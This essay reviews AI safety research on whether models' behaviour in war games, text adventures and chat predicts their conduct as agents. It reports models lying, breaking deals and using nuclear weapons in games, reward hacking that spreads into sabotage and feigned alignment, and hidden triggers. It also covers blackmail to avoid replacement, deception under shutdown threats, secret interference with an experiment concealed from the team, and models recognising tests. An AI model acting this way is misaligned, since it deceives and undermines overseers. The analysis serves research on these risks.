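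Larger Qwen3 models made more coherent errors on easy questions and less coherent errors on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that the models learned the target sooner than they learned to move towards it reliably. The researchers conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

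The experiments support this conclusion for errors on tasks with known right answers. They provide much less evidence about ambition, because ambition might show in what a model does when it succeeds. A woman who plans to take over her company may make scattered mistakes in her accounts, and studying those mistakes wouldn't reveal her plans. The researchers also point out that their tasks rewarded roughly what people wanted. They expect that if developers reward the wrong thing, consistent errors will dominate as models become more capable, because the models will pursue the wrong thing more accurately.

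One reason the paper gives for the incoherence is that small deviations accumulate over a long series of actions unless something corrects them. Averaging several independent answers to the same question reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers, but an agent acting in the world usually can't go back and try again. An agent that completes a task of many hours must therefore be correcting its drift somehow, which fits Soares's claim. The models in the study had much shorter time horizons than Claude Mythos Preview, so their incoherence is poor evidence about agents that have since become far better at staying on course.

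## Models that play games of war and negotiation

In a war game, researchers can watch a model pursue an aim through many moves and setbacks, even an aim that nobody would let it pursue in real life. In recent games, models have lied to allies, broken agreements and fired nuclear weapons. It isn't obvious what the researchers learned about the models from this behaviour.

Researchers certainly learned something about capability from these games. A model that reassures a rival for ten turns and then attacks has tracked what the rival believes and chosen when to act, and a real betrayal would need the same skills. How well those skills transfer depends on how much of the real task the game includes. A chess program's skill is limited to chess, but a negotiation game involves persuasion, which also works on people outside the game. It still leaves out much of what makes a real war or coup difficult,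 such as raising money, keeping secrets for years and dealing with people who never agreed to play.

Ruthless play is much weaker evidence of disposition, because kind people also play ruthlessly. Suppose 10 in every 100 models are secretly ambitious. If the game rewards aggression, perhaps 90% of the ambitious models will play ruthlessly, and so will 80% of the others. That makes 9 ambitious models and 72 unambitious ones, so a model that plays ruthlessly has a 9 in 81 chance of being ambitious, or about 11%, compared with 10% before the game.

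Restraint looks more informative. On the same figures, only one of the 19 models that hold back is ambitious, or about 5%. But an ambitious model that suspected a test might hold back on purpose, and if ambitious models held back as often as the others, restraint would be no evidence of whether a model is ambitious. Restraint is also poor evidence that a model can't plan an attack, because a model that holds back for lack of skill could make the same moves as one that holds back because it was trained to avoid violent language.

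### The lazy person at the board game

Yudkowsky and Soares use board games to argue that mildness doesn't last. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they remark that many people who seem lazy "perk up and grab lots of resources" when they play one. They take this as a sign that these people were ambitious all along and lacked only an easy outlet. On this reading, a mild AI may simply not yet be capable enough to make large gains easily.

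The behaviour is equally consistent with ambition that is confined to a game. A Risk player tries to conquer Asia because the rules make conquest the goal and her friends have agreed to play, and her ambition ends when the game does.

A board game, like the genie who offers to end malaria, removes the harm as well as the effort, which helps us choose between the readings. Greater ability would make real gains easier but not harmless. If only the effort was holding the Risk player back in ordinary life, she should start grabbing things there once it became easy, but if the harm was holding her back, she should go on refusing.

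Her friends could separate the two by changing the game. Suppose they play for money, and one of them won't be able to pay his rent if he loses. The moves are as easy as before, but many players would now ease off. If she didn't, her friends would learn something about her that they hadn't learned from years of ordinary Risk. The board-game remark is therefore good evidence that people who look lazy may want a great deal when getting it hurts nobody, but it is poor evidence that they would still want it if it hurt others. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that nobody knows how to give an AI scruples as reliable as hers. That may be true, but the remark about board games doesn't support it.

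Confinement also depends on the player knowing that it is a game and keeping her moves inside it. If someone had secretly connected the board to real armies, she would do terrible harm without any change in her character, but we would expect her to stop as soon as a general rang up to explain. If she read a friend's messages under the table to find out his plans, she would be making moves outside the game. Models don't always stop when they are given evidence that the harm is real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model in a simulated hacking exercise carried on with an attack even after the researchers had added a great deal of evidence that its target was a real person.

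### Cicero

Diplomacy is a board game about Europe before the First World War, and it is nearly all negotiation. Seven players talk in private, write their orders in secret and then reveal them together. The game uses no dice. Players need allies to do well, but the rules don't oblige anyone to keep a promise.

In 2022 Meta built Cicero, a program that played the board game Diplomacy against people. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) recounts that Cicero combined planning algorithms with a language model of 2.7 billion parameters, small by today's standards, and that it needed extensive training on games people had played. The planner used the board and the conversation so far to predict each player's probable moves. It then chose a move for Cicero, along with the moves it expected from the player Cicero was talking to. The language model wrote a message to fit those moves, and filters removed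 many messages that were nonsensical or unwise. When replies came in, the planner calculated again. Meta reported that over 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the average of its human opponents and ranked in the top tenth of those who had played more than one game.

Meta's researchers said they had designed Cicero to be largely honest. They had some reason to think so, since each message was supposed to match what the planner intended at the time. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of cases in which AI systems have misled people, disputes this and accuses Cicero of premeditated deception, broken deals and plain lies. Playing as France, Cicero made a commitment that the survey says it never meant to keep. As Austria, it attacked Russia after agreeing not to. Once, after its servers went down for ten minutes, it explained its absence by mentioning a girlfriend.

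These cases aren't equally damaging to Meta's description. The planner recalculated constantly, so Cicero could make a promise that matched its plan and break it two turns later because the plan had changed. The people it attacked would feel betrayed, but it wouldn't necessarily have lied to them. That doesn't excuse a commitment that conflicted with the plan from the start, and if the survey is right about France, "largely honest" was too generous. The remark about a girlfriend wasn't needed for any plan to win the game. The language model probably learned it from people, who do say such things when they disappear from an online game.

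*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) examines how much of Cicero's success came from talking. The researchers ran two dozen games between Cicero and people, with more than 200 hours of human play, and translated the messages into a formal notation to separate tactics from the rest of the conversation. Cicero consistently outplayed people, but it relied on its strategy and had difficulty with deception and persuasion. This is compatible with the survey, since a program can lie and be bad at it. But it makes Cicero's victories weaker evidence of a talent for manipulation, even in a game famous for treachery.

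Cicero's play, like a chess program's, is almost no evidence about ambition, because Cicero could only send messages and issue orders, and its planner dealt only with the game. A general language model is different because the same model may play Diplomacy and also answer a company's email, so it matters a great deal whether its habits of play carry over into other work. *Democratizing Diplomacy* presents software that lets any language model play the full game without the special training Cicero needed.

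### Points and good behaviour in text adventures

The MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which Alexander Pan and colleagues released in 2023, measures how far winning conflicts with behaving well. It consists of 134 text adventures in which the player reads a scene, picks one of several actions and earns points for reaching goals in the story. A language model labelled the games' more than half a million scenes for harm, deception and gains in power, so that the researchers could count how often each occurred as an agent played.

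Pan and colleagues found some tension between scoring points and behaving ethically, which they could reduce by instructing a language model to behave morally. The model then did less harm and still played reasonably well.

The strength of the tension depends on the stories' writers, who decided whether betraying a friend leads to the treasure. The benchmark therefore can't show how often ruthlessness succeeds in real life. It shows more about training. Some of the agents learned to play by reinforcement learning, with points as the reward, and they learned to be ruthless where that scored points without anyone telling them to. The Risk player knows that her points are pretend, and she is much the same person after an evening's play. Training on points changes a model, so its developers have to find out afterwards whether it has become more ruthless only in games.

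### Simulated nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, ran the most detailed recent war games. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

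On every turn, a model assessed the situation and its rival's honesty, then predicted the rival's next action. It then declared an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the declared intention. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 options that ran from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave each option a number, up to 1000 for the last, but showed the models only descriptions in words. The side that took the more aggressive action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game outright. At nuclear levels, there was a 5–15% chance of an accident that made an action more extreme than the one the model had chosen.

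In nine games, the models were told only that play would stop after 40 turns. In the other twelve, the scenario set a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and the side with more territory at the deadline would win. The win counts in the table exclude games that models played against themselves.

| Model | Open-ended games won | Deadline games won | Games in which it reached tactical nuclear use or beyond | Actions that matched the declared intention |
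|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 50% |

Payne counted tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up. Full nuclear war was still rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident pushed a less severe choice to the top of the scale.

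The models' play is impressive evidence of capability. Claude's predictions of its rival's next action missed by only 85 points on average. At low levels of conflict, its actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, but in the middle range, where nuclear threats begin, 70% of its actions went further than it had announced. Payne interprets this as a deliberate strategy of building trust and then exploiting it. The models also made bad mistakes. Gemini twice dismissed the chance that GPT-5.2 would carry out its threats, and lost both games.

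GPT-5.2's results show that restraint in one setting can be a poor guide to behaviour in another. In the open-ended games, it reached tactical nuclear use in only 17% of cases and lost every match against another model, often while correctly describing how its rival was taking advantage of it. Someone who had seen only those games might have thought it harmless or inept. In the deadline games, it reached tactical nuclear use every time and won three-quarters of the matches.

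Payne also draws conclusions about the models' dispositions, describing Claude as a calculating hawk, Gemini as a madman and GPT-5.2 as Jekyll and Hyde, though he stresses that these characters depend on context. He suggests that training on human ratings made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate, that the prospect of certain defeat could overcome this reluctance, and that some restraint survived even then. In both games that ended in full nuclear war, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action, and in one of them its output mentioned limiting its strikes to military targets. Payne acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can prove that training was the cause.

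The design supports the capability claims much better than it supports these claims. Payne told the models much about how to behave. In one scenario he told them that whoever struck first would probably survive and that success required decisive nuclear action. In another, he wrote that the nuclear taboo existed for good reason but that all options had to be considered when the alternative was national annihilation. The models took such hints into account. Claude, for example, justified one nuclear threat by citing the instruction that its opportunity might not come again. The scoring also penalised concessions, so a model that never conceded may just have been trying to win.

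Some of the traits the models showed came from their assigned roles. Payne supplied a biography that described the leader of one of the two states as unpredictable, cunning and fond of dramatic gestures. When Gemini played that leader and called its unpredictability a tool, it was partly repeating this description. Payne answers that each model played both leaders and behaved distinctively in either role. This is a reasonable reply about the differences between models, since they all had the same biographies, but it doesn't show how any of them would behave without one.

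The table also makes the effect of deadlines look more certain than it is. If GPT-5.2's six wins had fallen at random among its twelve games, it would have lost all four open-ended games about 3% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the deadline games also had different stories, and two of the four deadline scenarios threatened the player with destruction, as Payne concedes. In his favour, GPT-5.2 also turned to nuclear weapons in a race for minerals, where only wealth and technology were at stake. He also mentions early rounds in which it played the first-strike scenario without an enforced deadline and held back, although his list of the 21 games doesn't include them.

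Payne says that GPT-5.2 spent 18 turns building a reputation for restraint and then used it to take Gemini by surprise. But on the turn when it struck, GPT-5.2 had declared the same nuclear campaign that it chose. Gemini was surprised because it couldn't see the declaration until the turn was over, but GPT-5.2 had not lied about what it was going to do. It may have been planning an ambush all along, or it may have reacted to the approaching deadline, and its moves would look the same in either case.

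None of this undermines Payne's advice to test models under time pressure before trusting their restraint, because that advice depends only on the change in behaviour, whatever its cause.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked models for advice on single decisions instead of having them play a game. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, which the researchers expanded into 9,514 prompts by changing which country had the leading role and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Eight models answered each prompt five times. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for Zhipu's GLM. These rates can't be compared directly with Payne's, because a model playing a game has many chances to go nuclear instead of one. But they suggest that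 these models aren't ready to use nuclear weapons every time they're asked about war.

Jensen and colleagues are stricter than Payne in that they attribute a tendency to a model only if it survives changes that shouldn't matter, such as asking again or reordering the options. The five answers a model gave to each escalation prompt all agreed in just 43% of cases. If a model often gives different advice on the same crisis, the character inferred from a dozen games must be partly due to chance. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, which might reflect a stereotype or a sensible judgement about a weak state's position.

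### The same choice as a game and as real life

Payne never compares a crisis that the models think is a game with one they think is real. A better test of disposition would offer a model the same choice twice and change only what it believes about the choice. If the model betrayed its partner in the game but not when it thought the partner was real, its ruthlessness would be limited to games. Betrayal in both cases would mean that its play was a good guide to how it treats partners it thinks are real. Researchers can easily reword the scenario, but they can't be sure that the model will believe the new version.

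*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) used a public goods game, in which each player decides how many of 20 tokens to put into a common fund. Everyone benefits from the fund, so a selfish player keeps the tokens and benefits from the others' contributions. The researchers also presented the game as a community project with members and investments, without changing the mechanics. The share of free riders with o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, fell from 69.3% to 45.7%. With Meta's Llama 3.3, it was zero in both versions. The researchers conclude that the story didn't significantly change the models' core behaviour, which they attribute to strategic calculation. They are right that the contrast between the two models remained, but o1-mini's free riding fell by a third, which is too much to ignore when asking whether ruthlessness is confined to games.

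*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from realistic dilemmas and measures how sensitive models are to a game-theoretic framing. In one of its 1,535 scenarios, two defence ministers must each decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or race ahead. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each is better off racing whatever the other does, but both are worse off if both race than if both hold back. Across the scenarios, models failed to choose the option with the best total result 39% of the time, and the researchers name framing as one of the biases behind these failures. One possible reason, given in *Framing the Game* (2025), is that a table of payoffs signals to a model that its task is a game.

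If models do become more selfish when a choice looks like a game, some of their ruthlessness may be limited to games. Another possible explanation is that numbers make the selfish option easier to work out. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) gave models the same strategic problem as an abstract game and as a chief executive's financial decision, and measured how well they inferred what their opponents were doing. The researchers suggest that the extra storyline leaves smaller models with less capacity for this inference. A model that cooperates more in a realistic story may be kinder in that setting, or it may be worse at working out how to win.

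Meaningless changes to a game can also have large effects. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that changing only the units of the payoffs shifted cooperation by up to 0.636 on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest shift was in xAI's Grok, and the five models often moved in opposite directions. So if a model plays differently after researchers turn a game into a story, that does not necessarily mean it took the story for real.

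The results also depend on which game the researchers choose. Claude was the hawk in Payne's crises, yet in the prisoner's dilemmas of Cobben and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 chose the option that was best overall 98% of the time, against 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Opus 4.5 is a later and larger model than the Claude that Payne tested, so it may have different dispositions. But Payne's game also included territory, deadlines and advice to press every advantage, which the dilemmas lacked. Someone who saw only one of these experiments would probably form a confident view of Claude, and that view would be very different depending on which experiment they saw.

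Studies of lying meet similar difficulties. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) had agents compete in a game about sustainability and announce what they would do next turn. Their actions contradicted 44% of the announcements when the rules gave no permission to lie, and 65% when the rules explicitly allowed it. The researchers conclude that permission amplifies an existing tendency to deceive. Some of the 44% may be changes of plan, though, as with Cicero's broken promises. The increase is better evidence of lying, because agents have no obvious reason to change their plans more often when they may lie. It came mostly from agents that named one target and attacked another, which happened twice as often once lying was allowed. These agents lied more because the rules allowed it, as poker players do when they bluff.

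*Lying to Win* (2026) tested whether stakes outside a guessing game would lead models to deceive the other player. None of the models did so under ordinary conditions, or when the researchers only stressed winning and losing. When the researchers threatened to shut the model down if it lost, Gemini 2.5 Flash deceived in 26.72% of games and Qwen3 in 42%, while GPT-4o never did. The two that lied weren't just playing to win, since they had been honest when only winning was at stake. They might have a real aversion to shutdown. But the threat was only a sentence in the prompt, so they might equally have been continuing a familiar story in which a threatened machine fights back. The same doubt applies to Anthropic's experiment in which models resorted to blackmail at an invented company.

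*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) compares hypothetical gambles with ones the researchers present as having real consequences, such as changes in access to computer chips. They take no position on whether the models believe the consequences are real. In their basic test, a model chooses between a sure payment and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, which is worth 10 on average. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was cautious, treating the gamble as worth 7.57 tokens. GPT-5.6 treated it as worth 9.49, which the researchers count as risk-neutral.

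Mikaelson and colleagues conclude that newer models are more consistent because they increasingly just calculate expected value. Many of the leading models paid surprisingly little attention to the stakes or to legal and moral limits. Claude Opus 5 was an exception: it was more cautious and more sensitive to context. The researchers warn that models' choices between lotteries may not predict how they behave as agents.

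If the finding extends to agents, games will become better tests of disposition, because a model that handles tokens and real money in the same way will show in a game how it behaves when the stakes are real. The finding would also remove the main reason for thinking that ruthlessness can be confined to a game. A ruthless Risk player is safe to be around because she sees taking Kamchatka from a friend as completely different from taking his house, even when both would be easy.

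## Models that behave well in conversation and badly elsewhere

Just as the Risk player is ruthless only in the game, a model might behave well only in conversation. It could be honest and considerate whenever someone chats with it, but cheat or sabotage its work when it has tools and a job to finish. Most people only chat with models, so a model like this would seem harmless to nearly everyone who used it.

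Researchers at Anthropic produced such a model in an experiment described in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, November 2025). "Misalignment" means that a model's behaviour conflicts with its developers' intentions, usually in a harmful way, and "RL" stands for reinforcement learning.

### How cheating at programming spread

*Reward hacking* means earning the reward in training without doing the task the reward was for. In programming tasks, the scorer usually runs tests on the model's program, and the program can pass them by containing the expected answers instead of computing them. MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a model on programming tasks with loopholes like this, after giving it information about some of them, and it learned to cheat.

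The researchers had rewarded nothing worse than cheating, but the model also began to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious people, sabotage safety research and pretend to share its developers' aims. Researchers call it *emergent misalignment* when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to many other kinds.

MacDiarmid and colleagues trace the spread to associations the model learned from text. Characters who cheat in human writing tend to be bad in other ways, so a model that learns to predict that writing learns to connect the two. Rewarding the model for cheating may then strengthen the whole character, not just the habit of cheating. If this explanation is right, the imitation that Byrnes credits for models' niceness is also why rewarding a little cheating could make them nasty.

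The researchers then gave the model ordinary safety training, rewarding it for good answers to chat-like prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reduced its misalignment to zero on chat-like tests, but that up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained on tests where it worked as an agent. For example, if the model had misbehaved in 40 of every 100 runs of an agent task before safety training, it might still have misbehaved in 28 afterwards.

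Training may have changed the model's responses to the kind of prompt used in training and left the rest mostly as they were, in which case the model need not have been hiding anything. A scheming model that had learned to be careful in conversation could have produced the same figures. In both cases, someone who only chatted with the model would have seen no sign of a problem.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, describe a replication at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, of the finding that misalignment can spread from cheating. They trained Meta's Llama 3.3 on 103 programming problems whose tests they had altered to be wrong, so an honest solution would usually fail. The models that learned to cheat did so almost every time by the end of training. Their misalignment rose at about the time they began cheating, while models that never learned to cheat showed no such rise.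 This is good evidence that cheating caused the rise.

One of their tests comes close to measuring ambition. The model acts as a trading assistant at an investment firm and learns that the firm will expand the AI trading programme if one more human manager breaks the rules. It then has a chance to frame someone. Most signs of emergent misalignment are less specific to ambition, and a model that gives cruel advice doesn't necessarily want money or influence.

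### Permission to cheat

When Jose and Stastny trained models on a version of the tasks with the loopholes closed, the models did not become misaligned. But developers can't expect to find every loophole in thousands of tasks. MacDiarmid and colleagues also had success with safety training on a wider variety of situations, and with *inoculation prompting*, in which developers tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this case. The model still learned to cheat, but its misalignment in other situations was 75–90% lower. Anthropic has started to use this method to train Claude.

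A model that cheats with permission is less likely to develop a general tendency to cheat, just as someone who breaks truces in the board game Risk doesn't become a liar by doing so.

In Jose and Stastny's replication, models that had permission to cheat scored about as well on the misalignment tests as models that had never learned to cheat. They mention another replication on different models that found no measurable benefit, so whether permission helps may depend on the model or details of the training.

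They also tried to give a model the same idea in advance, by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses in their tasks. The model seemed to accept this completely. It spoke well of reward hacking when asked, defended its view in debates and approved of examples of its own cheating. Then they trained it on the tasks with loopholes. On a scale where higher scores mean more misalignment, models trained this way scored between 0.37 and 0.55, while cheating models that had never seen the documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36. The model's stated opinions about cheating were therefore a very poor guide to how learning to cheat would affect it.

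### Models with triggers

Jan Betley and colleagues had discovered emergent misalignment earlier in 2025, without any reinforcement learning. In *Emergent Misalignment*, they trained models on examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user. The models then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 20% of the questions, and to 65% when the researchers reworded the prompts to resemble programming tasks. Another model in the study showed misalignment only when the prompt resembled its training data.

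Dubiński and colleagues investigated how easily developers could produce such a model by accident. In one experiment they trained GPT-4o on recipes, 80% of them normal and 20% for fish with a poisonous ingredient. None of the model's answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were when the user was bored on a fishing trip. A reminder of the sea was enough to bring out other kinds of bad behaviour besides suggesting poisonous fish.

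The table gives results from the paper's other experiments. The cue was usually an instruction to write the answer as code. For the model trained on examples where users requested insecure code for teaching, the cue was a note that the question was for a class.

| Model and training | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | Misaligned answers with a cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code and 10% good conversations | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
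| GPT-4.1, 90% insecure code and 10% good conversations | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code that users requested for teaching | Near 0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 good conversations | Near 0% | 0.41% |

A model can fit a mixture of good and bad examples in two ways. It can become somewhat worse everywhere, or it can learn which features go with the bad examples and become worse only when those features appear. Adding good conversations penalises the first solution much more than the second. The last row is fairly encouraging, since only about one answer in 240 was misaligned even with the cue. But a test using only the ordinary questions would have found no problem with any of the four models, including the one that gave misaligned answers 43.3% of the time in the right setting.

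Inoculation prompting can create triggers as well. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, all in an unusual format. When they asked for its name in that format, the model identified itself as Hitler 31% of the time. They then repeated the training with an added instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Most of the resulting models rarely or never identified themselves as Hitler without special instructions, but did so nearly every time when given the training instruction. Some also did so when told never to adopt unexpected characters, apparently because the wording was similar.

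These experiments are small, and none used reinforcement learning. The triggers were also weaker under conditions closer to Anthropic's training. For one dataset of deliberately wrong answers, misalignment under the training instruction was 21.6% when GPT-4.1 learned from another model's answers and 11.6% when it learned from its own. Including written reasoning in the training helped another model. The results are a good reason to test inoculated models with many different instructions, but they do little to justify stopping inoculation.

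The kind of person a model is talking to can also trigger bad behaviour. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) rewarded 11 small models for pleasing simulated users, half of whom wanted approval for bad decisions. One model learned to tell an aspiring fashion model who wanted to stay thin that she would be a fool not to try smoking. When a tired new parent asked about smoking, the same model suggested healthier ways to relax, so the parent would have had no reason to suspect it.

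Eshuijs and colleagues also checked whether standard safety tests could have predicted which models would learn to do this, and most of the tests could not. Scores on MACHIAVELLI, the set of text adventures, had almost no relation to how much the models later exploited users who asked for advice like this. A test of flattery predicted the exploitation well in that setting, where the model had to work out what the user wanted to hear. With only 11 models, the study could easily have missed a moderate relation, but these tests can't replace watching what a model does after its training.

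### The blackmail experiment

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave models from several companies control of an email account at a fictional firm. In one version, the model had the goal of serving American interests. It read that the firm was changing direction and would soon replace the model, and that the executive responsible was having an affair. Many models threatened to expose him. Fortune (2025) reported blackmail rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1.

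In another version, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test. It resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it said it was being tested.

A model that behaves better when it thinks someone is watching would produce figures like these. But the researchers didn't control which runs the model believed were real, so something else may explain the difference. For example, when the model happened to think carefully, it might have been more likely both to notice that the story was artificial and to reject blackmail.

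Critics thought the scenario was too contrived to provide much evidence about real behaviour. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, compares research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape researchers badly wanted the animals to talk, relied on striking anecdotes and unknowingly prompted the signs they hoped to see. The blackmail scenario ruled out other ways for the model to reach its goal and put it under strong pressure, as its designers acknowledged. Summerfield and colleagues conclude that the blackmail study shows models can produce harmful behaviour but provides relatively little evidence of how inclined they are to do so. They compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without being likely to hurt anyone after the show.

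They also want experiments to include a harmless version for comparison. Suppose a model is told to recommend one dessert and then learns that another is better. If it sometimes recommends the second, nobody would call that scheming. A model told both to finish a task and to shut down may be wavering between its instructions in the same way.

*Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations*, a forum post, defends *Agentic Misalignment*. It argues that the experiment was meant to find out whether the behaviour exists and what circumstances bring it out, not to measure typical behaviour. The post takes the high rates across all the major companies' models as a sign that the result was not a fluke. It also suggests measuring how long it takes people to get a model to misbehave, which would give some idea of how likely misbehaviour is in ordinary use.

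The critics are right that we can't infer from a rate of 96% how often an office assistant will blackmail someone. But the experiment is still useful, as its defender says, because if companies run millions of agents, some of them will end up in rare situations. The comparison with an actor also doesn't easily explain Claude Opus 4's figures. An actor should be more willing to play the villain when he knows it is only a play, but Claude blackmailed less often when it said it was in a test. It might still have been playing a different part, an AI that passes tests of its ethics.

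Anthropic later investigated why its Claude 4 models had behaved this way. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether some part of training had encouraged blackmail. They concluded that the models had misbehaved mainly because nearly all of their safety training consisted of conversations without tools. When the model became an agent in an unfamiliar crisis, it fell back on what it had learned from text and continued the prompt as a dramatic story about an AI. In a similar scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI had a name other than Claude.

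This supports the view that the model was playing a part. That isn't very reassuring, because an agent that treated a real office as a scene from a thriller would still send the threat. The evidence also shows that models can be pleasant to talk to and behave badly elsewhere for different reasons. MacDiarmid's model had learned bad habits from cheating, while the Claude 4 models had apparently never learned how a good agent behaves.

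### Passing a test after practising for it

Kutasov and colleagues tried several ways to fill the gap, first training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations much like those in the tests. This reduced its average misalignment rate only from 22% to 15% across scenarios about blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. When the examples also explained why the AI was refusing, the rate fell to about 3%.

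They then trained the model on ordinary conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. The AI had no tools and faced no temptation itself. This training worked as well as the largest collection of practice temptations, with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. So training on conversation can improve an agent if it teaches the model reasons that also apply elsewhere.

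Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, on temptations like those in the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. Claude Opus 4.5 did not have this training and scored about the same on the test. But in situations unlike those in Sonnet 4.5's training, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5. A test that resembles a model's training can miss such differences, so evaluators also need to test models in unfamiliar situations.

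Kutasov and colleagues, who are reporting on their own company's models, say their methods can't yet rule out situations in which Claude Opus 4.5 would take catastrophic action. They also don't claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that reward cheating.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures in newer models. In one invented scenario, an AI agent at a research laboratory has objected to an experiment on another model, and its team has decided to go ahead anyway. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and concealed this from the team in 11 of them. Of the eleven other models, only Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly, in one run. Many of the others, including Claude Opus 4.6 in 13 of 20 runs, interfered without permission but told the team.

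The researchers warn against using these numbers to rank models, because they searched for scenarios in which particular models would fail. The results are more useful for showing that a model can be misaligned without being ambitious. The agent objected out of concern for the other model's welfare, and it interfered with one experiment without trying to gain lasting power. A system with modest aims can still deceive the people it works for when it strongly objects to something.

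### What a calm conversation is worth

People who use a well-behaved model every day become more confident that it is safe. They can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, to work out how much more confident they should be.

Suppose that 10% of AI systems are badly disposed, meaning that they would do serious harm in some situations. In ordinary conversation, 90% of the bad systems look calm, and so do 99% of the good ones. The probability that a calm system is bad is then

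P(bad given calm) = (0.90 × 0.10) / (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.99 × 0.90) = 0.09 / 0.981 ≈ 9.2%.

Suppose there are 1,000 systems, of which 100 are bad and 900 are good. In conversation, 90 of the bad ones and 891 of the good ones look calm, so 90 of the 981 calm systems are bad. Seeing a system behave calmly therefore lowers the probability that it is bad only from 10% to 9.2%, because calm is almost as common among bad systems as among good ones.

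Now suppose that only 20% of the bad systems pass a harder test, while 99% of the good ones still do. Then 20 of the 100 bad systems and 891 of the 900 good ones pass, so the probability that a passing system is bad is 20 out of 911, or about 2.2%. Passing this test is therefore much stronger evidence that a system is good than one calm conversation is.

Even thousands of calm conversations with a model can add little evidence that it is safe if they are all of the same kind. If a bad system had an independent 10% chance of giving itself away in each conversation, and a good one a 1% chance of looking bad, fifty calm conversations would lower the probability that the system is bad to about 0.1%. But a system that misbehaves only when it has tools will be calm in its thousandth conversation for the same reason that it was calm in its first. If all 90 of the calm bad systems are like this,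 and the good ones stay calm too, a thousand more conversations will still leave 90 bad systems among 981. Even if the extra conversations exposed ten of them, the probability would fall only to 80 out of 971, or 8.2%.

The result depends heavily on how often a bad system would look calm. Someone who thinks that bad dispositions usually show might put the figure at 50% instead of 90%, and a calm conversation would then lower the probability to about 5.3%. Byrnes argues that the niceness of current models is mostly real, which is a reason to start by assuming that fewer than 10% of systems are bad, but it doesn't affect the estimate of how often a bad system would look calm. After chat-like safety training, MacDiarmid's model showed no misalignment on the chat-like tests, so for a system like that, calm conversation would be no evidence either way.

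### Models that recognise a test

A harder test is useful because bad systems tend to fail it, but it is less useful if they can tell they are being tested. Suppose bad systems recognise the test half the time and always pass when they do, and otherwise pass 20% of the time, as before. They then pass 60% of the time overall, and the probability that a system that has passed is bad rises from 2.2% to about 6.3%.

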